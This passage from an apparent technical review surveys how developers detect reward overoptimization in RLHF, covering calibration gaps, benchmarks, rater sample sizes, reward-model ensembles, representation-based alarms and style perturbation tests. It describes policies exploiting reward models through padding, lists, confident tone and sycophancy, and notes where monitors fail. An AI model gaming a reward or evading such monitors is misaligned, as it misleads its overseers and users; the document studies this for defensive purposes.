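| 800 | 86% | 45% | 41 points |

The predictions were already too high at step 200, when the answers were still improving. The calibration gap therefore gives a warning before the win rate falls. It doesn't show when the win rate peaks, because an overconfident reward model can still improve the policy for a while. Some reward models are also overconfident before training begins, so the developer should first measure calibration on the starting model's answers and track changes from that baseline.

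The measurements are more informative in combination:

| Proxy reward | Win rate against the start | On-policy accuracy | Calibration | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising as predicted | Well above 50% | Good | Raters agree that the answers are improving |
| Rising | Rising less than predicted | Well above 50% | Overconfident | The gains are real but the scores exaggerate them |
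| Rising | Flat | Near 50% | Overconfident | Training is adding things that raters don't value |
| Rising | Falling | Below 50% | Very overconfident | The reward model favors answers that raters reject |
| Flat | Flat | Near 50% | Good | The answers have become alike, and this reward model has little left to teach |
| Falling | Rising | Often below 50% | Wrong about the direction of change | The reward model undervalues a real improvement |

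The win rate measures the total effect of training so far, while on-policy accuracy indicates whether the next updates are likely to help. A checkpoint can beat the starting model 60% of the time and still have an on-policy accuracy of 50%, which means the earlier training worked but there is no reason to expect further training to help. The result in the top row of the table also occurs when raters approve wrong answers, because the test compares the reward model only with rater judgement.

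### Why agreement with old comparisons is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. Those comparisons normally show answers from the starting model or other models, and the policy soon stops writing answers like these during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes overoptimization as a case of this distribution shift.

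Let L₁(θ) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the starting policy, and Lᵢ(θ) its expected loss on pairs from the policy after i updates. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ° that minimize L₁, but the updated policy needs the parameters θ* that minimize Lᵢ. By definition,

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*),

and in general the two sides are equal only while the policy is unchanged. More comparisons of the starting policy's answers bring the reward model closer to θ°, so even unlimited data of this kind doesn't close the difference. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies.

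Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial task in which an action is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a tiny network. The reward model was accurate near the starting policy but quickly became less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell.

A low average error on a large test set doesn't solve the problem either. Fluri and colleagues state the general result in the title of a 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best available. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 times. Raters would score it 0, but the reward model scores it 5. The model correctly scores every other answer 1. The average error on the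 starting policy's answers is only 0.005, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two of the bad answers. A policy that gives only these bad answers has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the starting policy. With β set to 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.35 points, so the penalized reward rises from about 1 to 4.65 while the true reward falls from about 1 to 0.

Ackermann and colleagues say that collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers is one solution, but they consider it costly and slow. They propose reweighting the old comparisons instead. For example, if the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the winning answer and twice as likely to write the losing one, that comparison gets a weight of six (3 × 2). With exact weights and enough data, the reward model approaches θ*.

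For whole answers, the ratios become so extreme that a few comparisons can outweigh the rest. The researchers therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. Their method trains in stages, refitting the reward model before each new stage and measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, as judged by a gold reward model.

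Much of this gain may not come from the reweighting. In a single-run comparison, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Reweighting is also a poor substitute for new ratings when testing on-policy accuracy. A developer could use the same weights to estimate it from old comparisons, but the estimate would depend on the few old answers that resemble the new ones. If the policy has developed a behavior that the starting model almost never showed, the old data probably contains no judgments of it.

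### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks test reward models on fixed sets of answers, so they have the same weakness. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so it is a good guide for this use, known as best-of-n sampling.

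The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60 on the tasks. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often did not improve the policy. The researchers found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They reported only the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show how much a policy got worse if training continued.

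In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a silent failure that benchmarks missed. They compared two reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. They then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score over eight tests collapsed with RRM-32B, while it rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B. That gain came entirely from three tests of general ability, and scores in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following fell by up to 3.5 points.

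On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A typical unsound reason cited an answer's bullet points when the answer's real merit was its sympathy for the user. Across a handful of reward models, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The high correlations need confirmation from other groups because the sample is small, it includes models that Lai and colleagues trained to give better reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference reasons and graded the answers against them.

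Other studies also found that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rankings from three benchmarks of individual users' preferences had rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 with results after PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

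### How many comparisons it takes

Human preferences between similar models are noisy, so small differences need large samples. Suppose one checkpoint beats the starting model 55% of the time and another 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.48] / (0.55 − 0.52)² ≈ 4,300

comparisons for each checkpoint. If a comparison takes three minutes, that is about 215 hours of rating per checkpoint. The same standard gives these requirements for other questions:

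| What the developer wants to detect | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint beats the start, with a true win rate of 60% | 190 |
| A checkpoint beats the start, with a true win rate of 55% | 780 |
| A checkpoint beats the start, with a true win rate of 52% | 4,900 |
| The true win rate is 55%, where the reward model predicts 67% | 125 |

The last row describes step 200 of the padded run. Finding the exact peak of a run takes many human comparisons, but detecting that the reward model predicts too large an improvement can take far fewer. A developer with a small budget will learn more by testing the reward model's predictions than by ranking neighboring checkpoints.

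Comparing two checkpoints directly also requires fewer comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a checkpoint that beats the starting model 55% of the time beats one with a 52% win rate about 53% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 comparisons in total, instead of 8,700. All of these figures assume independent comparisons. Having ten raters judge the same pair reduces the noise for that pair but provides little information about how the model does on other prompts.

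Rare failures are harder to find. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random samples is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if raters find no failures in 3,000 samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples with no failures. These numbers assume that raters recognize every failure. If they notice only half, the true rate could be twice as high.

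### Combining a few human labels with many model scores

AI judges and reward models can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but they have biases. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct for these. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons of translation systems. The estimate is

λ × (average model score on the unlabeled pairs) + average of (human score − λ × model score) on the labeled pairs,

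where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the new checkpoint in 62% of 20,000 pairs that no human has rated. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and human raters prefer it in 55%. With λ = 1, the estimated human win rate is 62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%. The judge's bias affects both the 62% and the 61%, so subtracting one from the other cancels it on average, however large it is. This requires both sets of pairs to be random samples from the same source. Human labels on an earlier checkpoint's answers can't correct the judge on a later one, because the judge's errors may have changed.

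The saving depends on how closely the model's score difference between the two systems' answers tracks the human score difference from pair to pair. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between these differences, given the best λ and many more unlabeled than labeled pairs. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, 0.6 saves 36%, and 0.3 saves 9%. Because the correlation is squared, even a model that reliably prefers the wrong answer saves labels.

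For chatbots, the reduction in human comparisons may be small. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes in 68.34% of comparisons on data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37 and 13% fewer human comparisons. The 4,300 comparisons in the earlier example would fall to about 3,700.

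A badly chosen λ can make the estimate noisier than using human labels alone. Under the same assumptions, a developer who set λ = 1 would need about 27% more human labels. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) likewise warns that poor automatic labels can raise the number of samples needed. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier votes don't influence which comparisons come next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A developer who orders more ratings whenever a checkpoint looks suspicious needs one of the newer versions that allow for this.

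If the reward model itself serves as the automated judge, its scores may stop correlating with human choices on the policy's answers as the policy learns to exploit it. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the judge would save fewer human comparisons just when the developer most needed precise measurements.

### Stopping on an outside measure

A developer who has a trusted measure outside the reward model can check it at every checkpoint and stop training when it falls. *EvalStop* (2026) applies this idea to cloud platforms that train many models at once, stopping a run after k consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. In a simulator with both reward-hacking and healthy runs, the rule caught 99% of the hacking runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were hacking. Simple rules based on training progress or a loss plateau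 either stopped 65% of healthy runs or missed more than half of the hacking ones.

These figures depend on how the simulator generates scores, and real scores may be noisier or fall less clearly. If a run's quality never changed and each score had independent noise, any four successive scores would have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines in a row. Over 20 checkpoints, this would happen at least once in nearly half of such runs. The rule can also miss a run whose quality levels off without falling. A larger k reduces false alarms but uses more computing time before stopping a bad run. Whatever the value of k, the developer relies on the evaluation to measure what people want.

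Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, used an answer key to test a reward's calibration throughout training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,584 mathematics problems with GRPO. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, made without access to the key. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote 256 answers, which they checked against the key without using the results in training. This gave them 25,600 on-policy labels at almost no cost.

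The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a separate run where the reward came from the same underlying model's ordinary output probabilities. The average reward also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. In another run, on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the average predicted probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Because a reward can be well calibrated on one mix of prompts and overconfident on another, calibration should be broken down by difficulty and subject.

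The experiment shows that on-policy calibration is practical to measure, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF. It used one random seed, short runs and a reward built by the researchers' own company. It also used mathematics problems, which have an answer key, while developers use RLHF mainly for qualities that don't. Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The final models scored 76.8% and 75.5% on a standard mathematics test, a difference small enough to be noise. One unchanged checkpoint scored 74.85% and 73.90% when tested twice, so even a score based on an answer key can fall by about a point when the model hasn't changed.

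### How a held-out set wears out

A developer who tests every checkpoint on the same held-out comparisons and keeps the best one will overestimate its quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all as good as the starting model, and each is compared with it 1,000 times. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 win rates will be about 1.9 standard errors above the truth on average, so the chosen checkpoint will appear to win 53% of the time. In a new set of comparisons, it would win around 50%. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of their errors, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it.

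The problem grows when developers also use the set to choose the KL penalty, the reward model or the training data. Each choice favors whatever happens to do well on those prompts, even if no one trains on them. Having new raters judge answers to the same prompts corrects for luck in the earlier ratings, but not for developers having made choices that suit those particular prompts.

Public benchmarks may become less informative in the same way. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop is due to the harder format, where random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. But scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, and the team suggests that some developers may have fitted their models to the older benchmark.

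A developer can limit the damage by splitting the held-out prompts before training starts, using one part for routine checks and choosing checkpoints and leaving the other unused until the final choice. If the final test leads to another round of training, those prompts have influenced the model too, and the next final test needs new ones. Adding the new comparisons to the reward model's training data is often a good use for them, but they can then no longer serve as an independent test of that reward model.

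## Warning signs inside the reward model

Because fresh human comparisons are expensive, some researchers look for signs of overoptimization that they can compute at every checkpoint without new labels. They compare the scores of several reward models, examine how a model represents answers internally, or study the distribution of scores. These signals rely on judgments that raters have already made, so they are poorly suited to detecting the rater gap.

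### Scoring each answer with several reward models

Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons may agree on familiar answers but not on unfamiliar ones. If a policy exploits a quirk of one model, the other may not share it, and their scores will move apart. A set of reward models used together is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k of its k members:

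- mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k;
- minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k;
- variance-penalized: R̄ − λ · V, where V is the average of (R_i − R̄)² over the members.

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, λ is 0.5, and the spread is the standard deviation √V:

| Answer | Rater judgement | Five scores | Spread | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
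|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored fairly | 1.2 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.9 | 1.18 |
| Overscored by one member | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.40 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| Overscored by all members | 1.0 | 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 1.78 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first because of a single faulty score. The other two rules avoid this mistake, and the large spread in the second answer's scores reveals it. But all three rules rank the third answer highest, and its spread is no larger than that of the fairly scored answer.

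Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 46,000 pairs of answers, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

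In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty prevented any fall in the gold score, while using the mean did not when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

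The researchers also recorded the variance between members during PPO. When the policy maximized the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20% in the noisy case. Variance should therefore stay low when a developer penalizes it in training, which makes it less useful as an independent warning sign. It also started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold that works for one dataset may not work for another. These figures compare only the start and end of training, so they show that disagreement grows as a policy exploits a reward model, but not whether it grows before the gold score falls.

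Measuring the spread requires care because reward scores have no fixed zero, so one member might add 2 to its score for every answer to a question without changing any of its predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A developer with existing reward models can instead have each member score the current policy's answer and the starting model's answer to the same prompt, subtract one score from the other to cancel the arbitrary constant, and then measure the spread of the differences.

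### Errors that every member shares

Each member's score can be written as

R_i = rater judgement + b + e_i,

where b is the error common to all members and e_i is the member's own error. The spread depends only on the e_i. In the third row of the table, b is 0.8 and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the ensemble reports an uncertainty of about 0.2 and misses the 0.8 entirely. Adding members makes this worse in one respect, because their average settles more firmly on 1.8 while raters would say 1.0.

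Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how much of their error reward models share. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot answers, the standard deviation in accuracy among reward models of the same size was less than one percentage point.

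Their scores diverged once the researchers used them to choose answers. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models of the same size scored its choices:

| Reward model giving the score | Average score of a random summary | Average score of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| The one that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 |
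| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The measured overestimate was 0.25 using reward models with the same pretraining and 0.53 using those with different pretraining. The full overestimate may be larger, because all of these models learned from the same human comparisons.

A fine-tuning seed mainly changes the order in which a model trains on the comparisons. The features it uses to recognize a good answer come largely from pretraining. If pretraining left a model poor at distinguishing a confident tone from a correct answer, every reward model built on it would probably share that weakness. A new pretraining seed changes the initial weights and the sample of text, so some of these weaknesses differ between ensemble members and show up in the spread of their scores. But the members still share an architecture, a training method and the human comparisons. If 0.3 of the 0.8 excess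 reward came from accidents of pretraining and 0.5 from a pattern in the comparisons, varying the pretraining seed would expose only the 0.3.

The difference also mattered in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot with 220-million-parameter reward models and scored the result with a much larger one. With a single reward model, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered this score from 1.03 to −0.35. With the mean reward of five models that shared the same pretraining, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and with five that had different pretraining, it fell from 1.75 to 1.22. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones. Judgments from PaLM 2, which had not, showed more overoptimization.

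Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all members gave higher scores to the same feature. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training with the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers contained lists, as they did after training with any of three of its five members alone. In another task, where the reward measured whether a summary agreed with its source, every member led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

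Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but a policy can produce answers so unlike the training data that the members all extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose each member has learned, from answers with no more than five list items, to add between 0.09 and 0.11 points per item. For an answer with 30 items, they would add between 2.7 and 3.3 points. The spread of 0.6 points is small compared with the bonus, even though no rater has said that such an answer deserves one.

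Coste and colleagues' results look more encouraging partly because their labels came from another reward model. Their simulation reversed labels at random, whereas human raters may have systematic habits that a proxy learns and then exaggerates. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the reward.

### Reading disagreement as an alarm

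Eisenstein and colleagues tracked disagreement between reward models during training by sampling five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measuring how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell further when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining. They measured quality at the final checkpoint of each run, so the experiment links disagreement with overoptimization but does not show that disagreement gives advance warning.

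Like on-policy accuracy, agreement can also fall harmlessly when a policy's answers to a prompt become almost equally good. Measuring the spread of score differences against the starting model's answers avoids this problem, but an unfamiliar style can still increase the spread. If a policy starts putting a one-line summary at the top of each answer, and the old comparisons contain few such answers, the members may disagree about how to score them even if raters don't care about the summaries. Neither study measured how often this happens. A developer could estimate this before training by having another model restyle the starting model's answers without changing their content and measuring how much the spread grows.

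Developers can also hold out a second reward model and compare its scores with those of the one used to train the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues describe how Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their data. Both scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap may have understated the problem because both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data. Reward models built on unrelated base models would probably reveal more.

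Later research has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three full reward models with one network that has three output layers. This reduced the overoptimization seen under ordinary PPO in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Ensembles can also be made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Other methods average the parameters of several reward models or route each answer to specialized parts of one network.

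These methods can improve the reward with less compute, but they are less suitable for detection. Ensemble members that share most of a network are likely to share most of its errors. Averaging the parameters leaves one model that gives one score, so there is no disagreement between scores to monitor.

### Unusual answers in a compressed representation

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. Comparing these numbers across answers might reveal an answer that exploits the reward model, even when its score looks plausible. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model designed to make this comparison more informative.

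Let X be the text of the answers, S their internal representation and Y the recorded choice of the rater. InfoRM's training aims to maximize

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the rater's choice. The second penalizes other information about the text. Researchers call this an information bottleneck. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and is separate from the KL coefficient in RLHF.

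In practice, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of S, draws a random value from that bell curve, and passes the values to a small network that computes the score. Each dimension incurs a cost of

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer carries no information and has a penalty of zero. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the training loss if β is 0.1. Training therefore favors features that improve the predicted choices enough to outweigh their penalty. This should remove many accidental details, and InfoRM did lead to shorter answers than an ordinary reward model. But a feature that helped bad answers win many comparisons would still improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty, so the bottleneck cannot remove errors that come from the raters.

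Miao and colleagues used the representation to calculate a Cluster Separation Index:

1. Collect answers from the starting model and the current policy, and pass them all through InfoRM.
2. Group the policy's answers into clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without being told how many to expect.
3. Find the center of each cluster and measure its distance d_i to the nearest answer from the starting model.
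4. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, n_i, and add the results: CSI = Σ n_i · d_i.

If 100 answers form one cluster whose center is 0.5 from the nearest starting answer, the index is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If ten of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index becomes 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. Because the index is a sum, a developer has to use the same number of answers at every checkpoint.

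In a run on Anthropic's helpfulness data with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM only monitored this run. When it also supplied the reward, the index stayed much lower. On prompts from 16 datasets, jumps in the index coincided with the appearance of outliers.

Miao and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as ground truth. GPT-4 labeled answers as overoptimized if they were too cautious, departed from what the user wanted, or contained a lot of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the answers it labeled overoptimized were outliers in InfoRM's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers were often harmless, so a developer can't simply apply the same calculation to an existing reward model. The link between the jump and bad answers is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the index gives advance warning, because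 the runs used real preference data, which had no gold score to show when quality began to fall. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has "some latency".

They also propose an automatic stopping rule. At each check, it divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the result exceeds 10. If earlier changes averaged 5, the jump from 50 to 125 would give a ratio of 15 and stop the run. An index that rose by the same amount at every check would never trigger the rule. Even if each rise were twice the previous one, the ratio would not exceed 10 until the eleventh check. The rule is therefore better at catching a sudden collapse than a slow increase in padding.

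The index can also miss a change in how often a behavior occurs. If 2% of the starting model's answers flatter the user and all of the trained policy's answers do, the center of the new cluster may lie close to one of the starting model's flattering answers. The distance would then be small, and the index would stay low.

A later method compares each answer with the whole distribution of the starting model's answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction. If s is the representation of an answer, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting model's representations, the distance is

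D = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)].

A shift of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in a direction where answers normally vary by 1, but as five standard deviations where they vary by 0.1. If the representations follow a multidimensional bell curve, D² has a known distribution, so the developer can calculate how likely the starting model would be to produce an answer at least that far out. The method flags answers whose probability is below a threshold, such as 1%, and reports the share of the policy's answers that it flags. The baseline for comparison is about 1%, the share of the starting model's answers that should be flagged.

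In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward had much larger distances, while the policy's other answers stayed close to the starting model's. This suggests that a change in the policy does not by itself set off the alarm. However, the comparison uses ordinary training runs, and a calculated probability of 1% means only that an answer is unusual for the starting model. If InfoRM represents layout, a policy that adopts a harmless new layout could produce many flagged answers. The bottleneck lowers this risk for features unrelated to raters' choices, but it is supposed to keep features that raters prefer, so a new style they like could still be flagged.

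Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training. This improved their results, but it makes the distance less reliable as a monitor, just as penalizing an ensemble's variance makes the variance less reliable. If few answers are flagged, the policy may have learned to avoid unusual representations while still exploiting the reward in answers whose representations look ordinary.

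### Hidden states of the policy

The policy also has internal representations, called hidden states, which change throughout training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states for pairs of answers. The states were more similar when both answers had the same preference label than when one was preferred and the other rejected, and this difference was larger in deeper layers. The reward model also tended to give similar scores to answers with similar hidden states.

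A method called R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. In each group of answers to the same prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, so it needs no new labels. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had a win rate of 38.2% with R2M and 30.2% with the same training algorithm and a fixed reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

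This is only indirect evidence that hidden states could reveal overoptimization. Huang and colleagues used them to improve the reward and did not test them as an alarm, so there is no measured lead time or false-alarm rate. The correlation with score differences may mean that the states reflect what people prefer, or that they reflect whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. An alarm would have to distinguish good answers from equally high-scoring ones that exploit the reward model. Researchers can train probes to do this if they have labeled examples of exploitation.

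### What the distribution of scores can show

The easiest signals to collect come from the scores that training already produces. GRPO and similar methods sample a group of answers to each prompt, so a developer can log the standard deviation of the scores within each group. Huang and colleagues report that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group, especially late in training, when the answers have become more alike.

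A shrinking standard deviation shows when further training may become unreliable, but not whether the policy has settled on good answers or on a successful exploit. A harmless change to a more uniform style could also lower it. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 have the same effect on training as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model's errors are larger than the 0.01 gaps between the first four scores, the policy may be learning from noise. The developer should log the standard deviation before this rescaling, because the rescaled scores no longer show the change.

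Another simple check is to count the scores above the starting model's usual range. The developer records the score that only 1% of the starting model's answers exceed, then tracks the share of the policy's answers above it. If the scores follow a bell curve and their spread doesn't change, this share grows from 1% to about 9% when the average rises by one standard deviation, and to about 37% when it rises by two.

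The calculation gives the same result whether the answers have improved or the reward model is scoring them too high, so it cannot detect a failure by itself. It does identify answers for which the old comparisons provide little guidance. A developer with a small labeling budget could send raters some of these answers alongside a random sample, keeping the results separate so that the unusual answers don't distort the overall win rate.

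## Changing the style to see what the score rewards

A developer can investigate an unusually high score with a perturbation test. The developer keeps the answer's content fixed, changes one feature of its style, such as length, format, confidence or flattery, and scores it again. The change in score measures how much the reward model rewards that feature. The test needs no new human labels and also works on an AI judge.

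It helps to compare the difference with the one that a real improvement in content brings. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the answer is sound except that it recommends putting ice on the skin. These scores are invented:

| Edit to the answer | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | |
| Correct the advice about ice | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Turn the paragraphs into bullet points | 1.6 | +0.6 |
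| Repeat the main points until the answer is twice as long | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Remove words such as "usually" | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| Open by praising the question | 1.2 | +0.2 |

Adding bullet points raises this reward model's score more than removing a harmful error does. If the effects are additive, an answer with the error and all four style changes would score 2.5, and the reward model would predict that raters prefer it to the plain, correct answer 73% of the time.

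Some difference in score for style may be justified, because people may find bullet points easier to read. A difference of 0.6 predicts that raters will choose the bulleted version of the same answer 65% of the time. If they choose it 60% of the time, the difference should be 0.4, so the reward model's is 0.2 too high. This comparison is less helpful for confidence and flattery, because raters may like them even when they are misleading.

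The test can also show how much of a gain in proxy reward depends on style. The developer rewrites a checkpoint's answers in the style of the starting model and scores them again. If training raised the average score by 1.5 points and the rewriting lowers it by 1.2, only 0.3 points of the gain remain.

### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such tests on five open reward models, four recent and one older model built on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a padded correct one averaging 477, and a wrong one averaging 184. Padding should not change how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. The DeBERTa model did little better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually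 scored it above the wrong one when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

All five models penalized expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model had judged correctly. The models then scored the response that agreed with the user higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

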